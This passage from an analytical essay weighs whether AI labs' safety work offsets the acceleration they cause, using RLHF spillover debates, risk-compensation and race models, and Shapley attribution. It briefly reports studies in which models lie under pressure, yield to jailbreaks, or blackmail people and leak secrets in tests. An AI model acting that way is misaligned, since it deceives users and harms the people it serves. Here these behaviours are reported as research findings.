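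Legal duties also raise S₀. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce serious risks from them, so a lab that sells in Europe cannot count the work it requires as extra. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, as Gan describes. If every leading lab does such monitoring, it is hard to count any one lab's monitoring as extra.

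Safety work can still count as extra when a company's own charter requires it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its filing, the law requires it to balance its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. But its founders chose that charter, so the fairer baseline is a lab of the same size that obeyed the law and otherwise pursued profit.

Labs' statements about their motives don't settle whether their safety work is extra. Unlike a wind farm developer applying for carbon credits, a lab that is selling shares has reason to present its safety work as good business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. If so, the filing makes the work look more commercial than it is. When Anthropic addresses people who worry about AI, it has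 reason to stress how much safety costs.

The cost is real because, according to Gan, Anthropic has had more demand for compute than it could meet. But a high cost does not show that a lab would otherwise have skipped the work, since companies also pay real costs for product development.

The study of Indian wind farms suggests a better test, which is to compare a lab's safety work with that of its least safety-minded competitor. If the competitor does the same work on the same scale, the work probably pays for itself. The test can go wrong when labs copy each other. If a rival adopted a safeguard only because a more careful lab made it normal, the more careful lab deserves credit for both labs' use of it.

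### Four kinds of safety work

How much safety work is extra varies widely by type. Labs would most clearly train models to follow instructions anyway. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), a paper from OpenAI, found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Being able to sell a much smaller model is reason enough for a company to use the technique, and chatbot makers now do so routinely. When OpenAI and DeepMind researchers first developed the method in 2017, there was no chatbot market, so their work may well have been extra then. Wind power was similarly extra when it needed subsidies, but not once it became cheap.

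Safeguards against misuse are probably only partly extra. A lab has strong reasons to stop its model from helping a customer's employees commit fraud, and the law may punish it if a model helps someone build a weapon. But safeguards can also make a product worse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a set of classifiers that made it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers about weapons. They added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and made it refuse slightly more requests. A lab interested only in profit would probably choose something cheaper and weaker, and whatever a lab does beyond that minimum is extra. Running the classifiers is an operating expense and, unlike inventing them, adds no researcher-years.

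Interpretability has less obvious commercial value. A lab might use it to find out why a model keeps making a mistake, but it can usually train the mistake away without understanding the cause. So far, few customers choose a model because researchers can explain its inner workings. Most of this work probably passes the commercial test. But interpretability is also popular at universities, and some of the people who do it at labs would otherwise have done it there.

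Other kinds of research may more easily count as extra. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They identified three neglected areas in which they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much: deliberately building small models with dangerous tendencies to study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and the design of systems that are safe from the start. A lab that paid for work in these areas could make a good case that it was extra.

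Grants to outside critics are the least likely to pay for themselves. A company gains little from funding people who look for dangers in its products and publish what they find, apart from some goodwill and perhaps advance warning. But the grants add nothing if another donor would have supported the same critics. They may also make the critics more cautious, which would lower the value of each researcher-year.

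### Doing it sooner, publishing it and having access

Defenders of lab safety work have a good reply, which is that work someone would have done anyway might have come much later. If a lab develops a technique two years before anyone else would have, it provides two years of protection. How much this is worth depends on when those years fall. In Gan's 18-month scenario, most of the danger comes in the last 3 months. A technique that arrives in month 4 instead of month 10 is in place for those months either way, so the earlier arrival has little direct benefit. If it arrives in month 12 instead of month 18, it adds protection for nearly all of the worst period. Other researchers can also build on early work, which makes even the first case more valuable.

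Publishing safety research can be extra even when the lab would have done the research anyway. A company that improves its own model's honesty for commercial reasons would normally keep the method secret, since sharing it helps competitors. If it publishes the method, other labs can make their models safer, and academics can check and extend the result. The extra benefit comes from how others use the work, and it can be greater than the benefit to the lab's own models. It can also be zero if the other labs had already found the same method and not published it.

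Unlike outsiders, lab staff can also study a model before its release, examine its internal workings and run experiments that would exhaust a university's budget. A researcher who would have worked on safety at a university may therefore achieve much more inside a lab. In the account, this raises the exchange rate e but not the number of extra researcher-years. The argument is strong for research that needs the newest models but weak for theory. Some of the advantage exists only because labs choose not to give outsiders more access.

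### Displaced donors and researchers

Lab money may also displace other funding. If a lab pays for a project that a foundation was about to support, the foundation can spend its money elsewhere. Total safety spending still rises if the foundation funds other safety research, but not if it decides that AI safety now has plenty of rich backers and funds malaria work instead. Lab grants are less likely to displace other money when they go to existing funds that have more good applications than they can support, or to critics whom other donors avoid. Joint funds are harder to judge, because the philanthropists who contributed might have spent the same money on safety anyway.

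The supply of researchers may matter more than money. Suppose a lab hires ten experienced safety researchers, six of whom would otherwise have continued their safety work at universities or nonprofits. The lab's accounts show ten researcher-years, but total safety work has increased by only four. If the six become twice as productive at the lab, the increase is equivalent to ten. It could be less than four if they spend half their time on the lab's next product or can no longer criticize the lab in public.

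Hiring can have the opposite effect over a longer period. Well-paid jobs attract students to a field, and some of those students later leave the labs for universities, governments or nonprofits. Labs have also made safety research a more respectable career than it was ten years ago. It is unclear how many new researchers the labs have brought into the field and how many they have drawn away from independent work, so an estimate of S₀ should allow for both.

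### A rough estimate of S₀

These arguments are enough to give a rough range for how much safety work is extra. The example below uses a lab that pays for 100 researcher-years of safety work, divided among the four kinds. The division is invented, and the share of each kind counted as extra is a judgement based on the evidence above, allowing for displaced donors and researchers as well as commercial motives.

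| Kind of work | Researcher-years | Share that is extra | Extra researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | 40 | 0 to 10 percent | 0 to 4 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 30 | 20 to 50 percent | 6 to 15 |
| Interpretability | 20 | 50 to 80 percent | 10 to 16 |
| Grants to outside critics | 10 | 60 to 90 percent | 6 to 9 |
| Total | 100 | 22 to 44 percent | 22 to 44 |

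On these figures, S₀, the safety work that would have happened anyway, is between 56 and 78 researcher-years, which is more than half of the total. If the same shares applied to the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic uses for safety, extra safety work would take between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of its research compute.

A lab could improve its ratio by no longer counting instruction training as safety. It would then report 60 researcher-years, of which 37 to 67 percent were extra, but the number of extra researcher-years would hardly change. To increase that number, the lab would have to change the work itself. With 10 researcher-years on instruction training, 20 on safeguards, 50 on interpretability and 20 on outside critics, it would have between 41 and 69 extra researcher-years for the same total. If a lab published this breakdown of its staff, outsiders could narrow the range considerably,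 even without knowing its motives.

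## Does safety work itself speed up capabilities or encourage risk?

Safety work that a lab would not otherwise have paid for can still do harm, which the account records as leakage (L). Research meant to make models safer may also make them more capable, which is called capability spillover. Rivals may use a published safety method to ship products sooner. A lab that feels safer may also take more risk, which economists call risk compensation. The best-documented case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people still disagree about how much harm it did.

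### From alignment research to chatbots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the original model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, saw it as groundwork for the harder problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge without help. An early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising. By 2019 a larger team had a working version, and some of its members later built it into OpenAI's products. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

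In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argues that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped AI up very little. He thinks that training a model on examples of good dialogue works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable enough. He also thinks that holding it back would have delayed AI only slightly, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster when they noticed its progress. He guesses that all his work at OpenAI while he was working on RLHF, including some on early language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

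Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted this, disagreed. He thought feedback training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that he thought it wasn't commercially viable. But this argument relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without reinforcement learning. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and built for conversation, and because few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were.

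Two of OpenAI's earlier models offer a partial test. The company trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full reinforcement learning. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. However, both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison cannot show how a model trained without them would have performed.

Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release might have brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed that each extra dollar would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying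 Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Feedback training accounts for only part of that, since the interface and the stronger underlying model also mattered, so its spillover could be anywhere from a few days to about two months.

Another critic saw a tension in Christiano's defence. If others would soon have developed feedback training anyway, he can't take much credit for its safety benefits either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. A lab that claims two years of early protection from a method should also count two years of early commercial use, because using a different baseline for each would be baseline inflation.

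### Methods that rivals can use

A lab that publishes a safety method deserves credit for helping other labs make their models safer, but the method may also help those labs make money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other businesses access to an AI model. An unsafe model imposes costs on those businesses, so they will pay more for a safer one. Under the paper's assumptions, subsidies for safety work raise both the provider's spending on safety and its profits. A free method from a competitor works much like a subsidy, and the lab that uses it can spend the extra profit on capability research.

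Rivals will readily copy a method that makes models more useful, as they did with feedback training. They have less reason to copy a costly safeguard, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and copying it would not help them ship sooner. Some people worry instead that only careful labs will adopt such safeguards and then fall behind reckless ones.

Launching a product probably speeds rivals up more than publishing a method does. OpenAI published a paper on its use of feedback training in early 2022, but Habryka blamed the launch of ChatGPT late that year for an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had already trained a similar assistant and used it for research without releasing it. A lab can therefore do this research and avoid some of the effect on rivals by not releasing the resulting product.

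### Which safety tests track capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at the overlap between safety and capability across a whole field. They wanted to know whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After adjusting the columns to have the same average and spread, they found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best separated the models. Each model i then got a single score:

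capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. The team then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent would mean more capable models always scored safer, and −100 percent would mean they always scored less safe. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the team treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

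| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8 percent |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2 percent |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 percent |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7 percent |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2 percent |
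| Knowing how confident to be | RMS calibration error | 20.1 percent |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4 percent |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8 percent |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5 percent |

About half of the safety tests closely tracked capability, and it was hard to guess which ones would. ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool older models, had an 81.5 percent correlation with capability. Jailbreaks are also attempts to fool a model, yet more capable models were slightly worse at resisting them. More capable models also did worse on the weapons test, which is less surprising because a model loses points for what it knows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that we might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help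 someone design a weapon.

These correlations show that a lab could train a larger model and present its better scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. That would exaggerate the lab's safety work, S, but not add to L. The correlations do not measure spillover, which would require applying a safety method to one model and checking whether the model also became more capable. A high correlation is still a warning sign, because the easiest way to raise the safety score is then often to make the model more capable. Ren and colleagues think this has happened in research on supervising stronger AI, where many methods mainly improve performance on mathematics and other question-answering tests.

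Later work separates what a model knows from how it behaves. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to say something false, then asked them about the same facts neutrally. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 percent) but less honest (−59.9 percent). But honesty can improve without a larger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. These methods raised one model's honesty score on the same test from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent.

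The correlations depend on the scoring rule and the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. The test's main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly passed correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 among the first nine models. The team also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets. More knowledgeable models behaved worse in a first group of 21 (−0.44), but this pattern did not appear in 19 others (0.07). The 2024 figures came from models much weaker than today's, so they may no longer hold.

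### When safety makes a lab bolder

Drivers may go faster in a safer car, and a lab may release a more capable model once it has better safeguards. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell shows that this response can cancel the whole benefit of safety work. In his model, people outside a lab do an amount of safety work, S, and the lab then chooses how capable a system to release, C. If the system causes a catastrophe, the lab gets a payoff of zero. If not, it gets C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without AI. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is:

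P = exp(−C/S)

More capability lowers P, and more safety work raises it. The lab picks the C that gives it the highest expected payoff:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

At the best choice, a little more capability adds as much through a larger payoff as it takes away through extra risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − (C + k)/S = 0, so C = S − k. If S is less than k, the lab releases nothing. Putting C = S − k back into the first formula gives:

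P = exp(−1 + k/S)

If k is zero, P doesn't depend on S and is always exp(−1), or about 37 percent. When outsiders double the safety work, the lab doubles capability and the risk stays the same. This result depends on the assumption that the lab considers a world without AI as bad as a catastrophe.

Trammell thinks most labs would prefer a world without AI to a catastrophe, which makes k positive. Safety work then backfires, because a lab with too little of it would rather release nothing, and each further improvement in safety encourages the lab to take a larger risk.

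Part of the gain remains if the lab can use only a limited amount of capability. In the table below, outsiders double safety work from 2 to 4. The last column gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the lab had not changed its capability choice in response.

| Lab's situation | Capability chosen | Probability of avoiding catastrophe | If the lab had not responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0, no limit | 2, then 4 | 37 percent, then 37 percent | 61 percent |
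| k = 1, no limit | 1, then 3 | 61 percent, then 47 percent | 78 percent |
| k = 0, capability limited to 3 | 2, then 3 | 37 percent, then 47 percent | 61 percent |

With the limit, the probability rises by 10 percentage points instead of 24. Once the lab reaches the limit, further safety work brings its full benefit. Trammell suggests this is why safety work now does so much good in aviation. Early safety improvements encouraged people to fly, which led to more crashes, but today's airlines would gain little by flying recklessly.

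Evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster. Trammell expects that in most fields extra risk-taking cancels out only part of the safety gains, and he does not claim to know how strong the effect is in AI. When he wrote, safety concerns were not holding labs back much, so better safety could not have made them much bolder. He expected that to change as AI became more dangerous. OpenAI's chief executive has since said that the company may have to pace development, and a lab that slows down for safety could speed up again when it feels safer.

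Competition might strengthen the effect. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely only if the risk is low. Research that lowers the risk could therefore restart a race.

Offsetting makes risk compensation more likely because a lab can use it to justify accelerating. A lab that speeds up because it has paid for safety work resembles a company that emits more because it can buy carbon credits. The extra acceleration should be counted only once, under either A or L.

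### Can safety research make people too comfortable?

Some people go further and argue that technical safety research raises the overall risk. Suppose a company's leaders will release a model only if they think the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. The chance is 15 percent, so they wait. Safety research then lowers it to 9 percent and the leaders release the model, exposing everyone to a 9 percent risk they did not face before. If the leaders would have released it at 15 percent anyway, the same research lowers the risk by 6 percentage points.

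Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving some safety problems can speed up deployment. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise some problems but not others. If they delay deployment until the problems they recognise are solved, each solution brings deployment closer and leaves less time to work on the rest. Dai concludes that work on the most easily recognised problems may do more harm than good, and that helping leaders recognise an overlooked problem is almost as valuable as solving it. Others similarly argue that safety teams reassure regulators and investors more than they reduce the danger.

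One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for a problem they could see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Fixing visible failures speeds up deployment only if those failures would have delayed it. Dai also acknowledges Christiano's argument that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can tackle hidden ones. Safety teams do not always reassure people, since testing models for dangerous abilities may alarm regulators sooner.

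Nobody has measured how much safety research affects release decisions. The argument that it makes releases more likely is most convincing when a particular safety problem is the main thing stopping a release, but it is weak if the company would release the model anyway.

### How much spillover is acceptable?

Christiano doesn't think safety researchers should avoid spillover at all costs. He has suggested scoring their work as:

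safety progress − X × acceleration

Suppose it takes X units of safety progress to offset one unit of acceleration. A project with 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of acceleration is better than one with 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration, as long as X is less than 9.

The same calculation can be done in months. At the invented rate of one twentieth of a month per researcher-year, an additional researcher-year cancels about a day and a half of acceleration, so it does good on balance if it speeds up capabilities by less than that. Four years of Christiano's work would cancel about six days, slightly more than the few days by which he thinks it sped up capabilities. Each year of his early work may have been more valuable than the average researcher's, but the work also did much more harm than he thinks if Habryka's figures are closer to the truth.

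Christiano also roughly estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, they would speed up progress by less than 1 percent. Over four years, 1 percent is about half a month.

Others prefer research that adds nothing to general capability. They accept that a safer model may sell better and so hasten AI, but they think this effect is small compared with the effect of making models more intelligent. Christiano objects that this approach would lead researchers to neglect many useful problems, because unreliable and dishonest models are also bad for business.

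His rule is more sensible in principle, because a large safety gain can justify a small acceleration. In practice, labs would be estimating both quantities themselves and have a stake in the answer, so they could easily judge their own work too favorably. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety tests publish how closely scores on those tests correlate with capability, which outsiders could check.

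### Which kinds of safety work leak most?

Interpretability research seems to have contributed little to capabilities so far. One participant in the debate over Christiano's rule could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability work. Others expect that people who understand models better will eventually design better ones. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and in this paragraph.

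| Kind of safety work | Likely leakage | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | High | Good evidence of commercial use, but estimates of the acceleration range from days to about two months |
| Supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors | Possibly high | Moderate: the tests track capability, but nobody has measured spillover |
| Making models honest under pressure | Low spillover, some commercial benefit | Moderate: one study across models and one steering experiment |
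| Safeguards against misuse | Low spillover, but may encourage release | Moderate for spillover, theory only for release |
| Interpretability | Low so far | Weak: an absence of known cases |
| Tests for danger and outside criticism | Low, and may slow labs down | Weak: mostly argument |

A lab can reduce risk compensation through its choice of safety work. Trammell recommends making systems safer if the lab would release them anyway, and being more wary of work that mainly makes it safe to release systems the lab would otherwise hold back. He also suggests pairing safety work with a cap on capability, so that the lab cannot respond to the added safety by building a more dangerous model.

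## How much acceleration should be charged to one lab?

In the first section's invented example, the lab had a shortfall if its rivals were three months behind, but a small surplus if they were one month behind. Estimating the lab's acceleration, A, therefore requires estimating what other labs would have done if this one had never existed, or had existed but held back.

Gan's race model shows how much this matters. Three labs each put half of their compute into capability research and get through the period in which AI takes over AI research in 18 months. Suppose one of them almost stops:

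- If the other two carried on as before, they would still finish in 18 months, and A would be zero.
- In the model they ease off, from 50 to 35 percent of compute, because each is now likelier to win the commercial prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. By Gan's formula they finish in about 20 months, so A is about 2.
- If the third lab had never existed, the other two would take 27.7 months, and A would be almost 10.

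The last figure depends on the assumption that two labs working at a given pace create as much danger in total as three. Each lab is then responsible for half the danger instead of a third, which gives it more reason to go slowly. If the danger from each lab is fixed instead, A falls back to about 2 months even for a lab that never existed.

### Why labs think their share is small

The labs' main argument is replaceability, meaning that if one lab stopped, others would soon build the same thing. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Futurism quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".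 On this view, a careful lab that withdraws barely delays AI and leaves the work to less careful people.

Anthropic's own history offers some support for the view that when one lab holds back, another soon steps in. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research. ChatGPT appeared that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public arrival of such assistants by about eight months at most. But eight months would still be a lot of acceleration to attribute to one lab.

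Labs also argue that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety.

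Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how hiring can spread responsible practices between companies. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which usually then become much more interested in it. He also expects rivals to adopt published safety methods, and the public to oversee AI better when companies share their analyses of its risks. He claims that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower in these ways than if it did not exist.

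Other companies appear to have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, counts 11 companies that have since done so and finds that these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic can also study its most capable models before outsiders have access to them.

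These are real benefits, but they don't reduce A. They should be counted as offsets and, like any other safety work, only to the extent that they wouldn't have happened anyway. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind could publish similar policies within months, they may already have been working on them.

### How one lab speeds up the others

Replaceability makes A small only if rivals' speed doesn't depend on the lab. Kaplan's remark suggests that it does, since he was explaining how competitors' pace had influenced Anthropic's policy, and rivals probably respond to Anthropic too. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

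A new lab also brings in money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. Without Anthropic, some of that money and some of the chips would have gone to other AI companies. But investors who wanted to own part of a second or third leading lab may not have invested as much in the first. Large, long-term orders also give chipmakers a reason to build more factories, which eventually increases supply for everyone.

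A lab's reputation for responsible practices can help spread those practices, but it can also bring people into frontier AI who would otherwise have stayed out. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of its responsible practices. Some of them might have refused to work for a less careful company.

Rivals' behaviour after major launches suggests that one lab's release can speed up others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023. ChatGPT had appeared about ten weeks earlier, and Google advertised its Bard chatbot the same month as Microsoft's launch. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but warned that its lead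 might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Google had other reasons to build, so the timing does not show that Anthropic caused the spending. Nadella's statement is better evidence because he described the launch as a challenge to competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests why a new leader might make rivals less careful. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind pushed them towards the riskier kind. They bore the risk themselves, whereas a lab shares the risk of catastrophe with everyone else, so labs may have less reason to hold back. But a company with a board and a legal department may be less impulsive than a person playing a game.

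Anthropic's position has changed a good deal. In a 2023 statement, it said that it kept capability research private partly because it did not want to speed up AI, and that it had begun to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In a forum discussion of that statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it. The commenter doubted that the release of Claude fit this description, since Claude seemed better than anything then public, and thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up.

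According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company's core business plan by October 2026 was to use AI to improve AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. That would lower its A, but he does not say by how many months. A lab that follows others adds pressure and money, and a leading lab also shows the others what is possible. Anthropic's A is therefore probably larger now than in 2023.

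### When does an extra lab add danger?

Economists and philosophers have studied this with race models, which treat each lab as a player that weighs the prize for winning against the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first such model for AI. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

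Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε gains ε/µ in its chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams face a 50 percent risk. Adding a third team raises the risk to 67 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

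An extra team can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the formula for this case gives a risk of 4.7 percent for two teams and 3.1 percent for three, but the risk is back up to 4.0 percent for five.

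The model describes danger rather than when capabilities arrive. A new lab could make its rivals less careful without bringing any capability forward, and measuring the lab's effect only in months of acceleration would leave out that harm.

In a more recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

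New money has a different effect from splitting up existing money. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AI safer, because each firm can afford more safety work. A well-funded entrant could therefore have a large A and still be less dangerous than a poorly funded one.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even lead firms to delay deployment so that they can learn from their rivals' experience. This seems a poor description of the leading labs at present, but it might fit smaller companies.

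### Do rivals follow a lab that slows down?

If rivals slow down when one lab does, that lab has more influence over the pace of AI than replaceability suggests, so its A should be larger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan's results are less encouraging. When one of three labs almost stops capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three did the same.

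If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. In Gan's model of a race between n labs, the rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than n(n − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs this is always true. With three the prize must be more than 3 times as large, with four 8 times and with five 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to lead others to slow down in a field of two or three labs than in today's larger one.

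*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows steadily, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms can keep racing. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable but racing isn't. In between, either can last, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

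Armstrong and colleagues reached a different conclusion about secrecy. In their model, teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, but they choose a level of safety once and cannot react afterwards. Labs release new models every few months and can adjust their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide here.

These models also show that two of the labs' assumptions are in tension. The race to the top depends on rivals watching a leading lab closely and copying what it does, but a small A depends on the lab's speed hardly affecting those rivals. Both could be true if rivals copied the lab's safety practices and ignored its product launches, but they seem at least as likely to do the opposite.

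### Three labs with no acceleration

Even when every lab calculates its own effect correctly, the individual effects may not sum to the labs' combined effect. Suppose three identical labs are working towards the same dangerous capability. Without any of them, universities and slower companies would reach it in month 60. The dates in this example are invented.

| Labs at work | Month the capability arrives | Months gained by adding the last lab |
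|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – |
| One | 36 | 24 |
| Two | 25 | 11 |
| Three | 24 | 1 |

Each of the three labs uses the other two as its baseline and reports 1 month of acceleration. These reports add up to 3 months, but the labs together have brought the capability forward by 36, so no lab reports the other 33 months.

If each lab also has the corrected figures from the first section, with 2 months cancelled by additional safety work and half a month of leakage, each reports a surplus of half a month. Together, the three labs have cancelled 6 months, leaked 1.5 and accelerated AI by 36, a shortfall of 31.5 months.

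The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this gap. It averages what each lab adds over every order in which the labs could have arrived. Each of the three is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its share is:

(24 + 11 + 1)/3 = 12 months

The shares add up to 36, and each lab now has a shortfall of 10.5 months. Gan uses the same averaging to divide blame between two causes of racing, one of which is the contest for the commercial prize. Removing that contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common limit. Removing it second closes 39 percent, and the average is 65 percent.

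An obvious objection is that the Shapley value doesn't measure what would change if a lab stopped now, which is what a lab deciding whether to stop needs to know. Stopping would delay capabilities by 1 month, because the lab can no longer choose whether to enter before the others. If a charge of 12 months persuaded it to close, the world would gain 1 month and lose the lab's safety work.

That is right for deciding whether to stop, but someone who claims an offset is claiming to have cancelled a harm. For that claim, it makes more sense to use shares that add up to the whole harm. An airline, for example, counts the fuel its planes burn even if a competitor would have carried the same passengers.

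A lab could fairly ask for its safety work to be treated the same way, with some credit for work that others would have done anyway. But in this example, even if all 100 researcher-years counted, they would cancel only 5 months, and the lab would still be 7.5 months short.

The Shapley value is also hard to use in practice. Identical labs always get equal shares, so the method can show differences between labs only if someone can estimate an arrival date for every combination of them. That takes 8 dates for three labs and 32 for five, and only one date in each case is known from history.

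### What would narrow the estimate?

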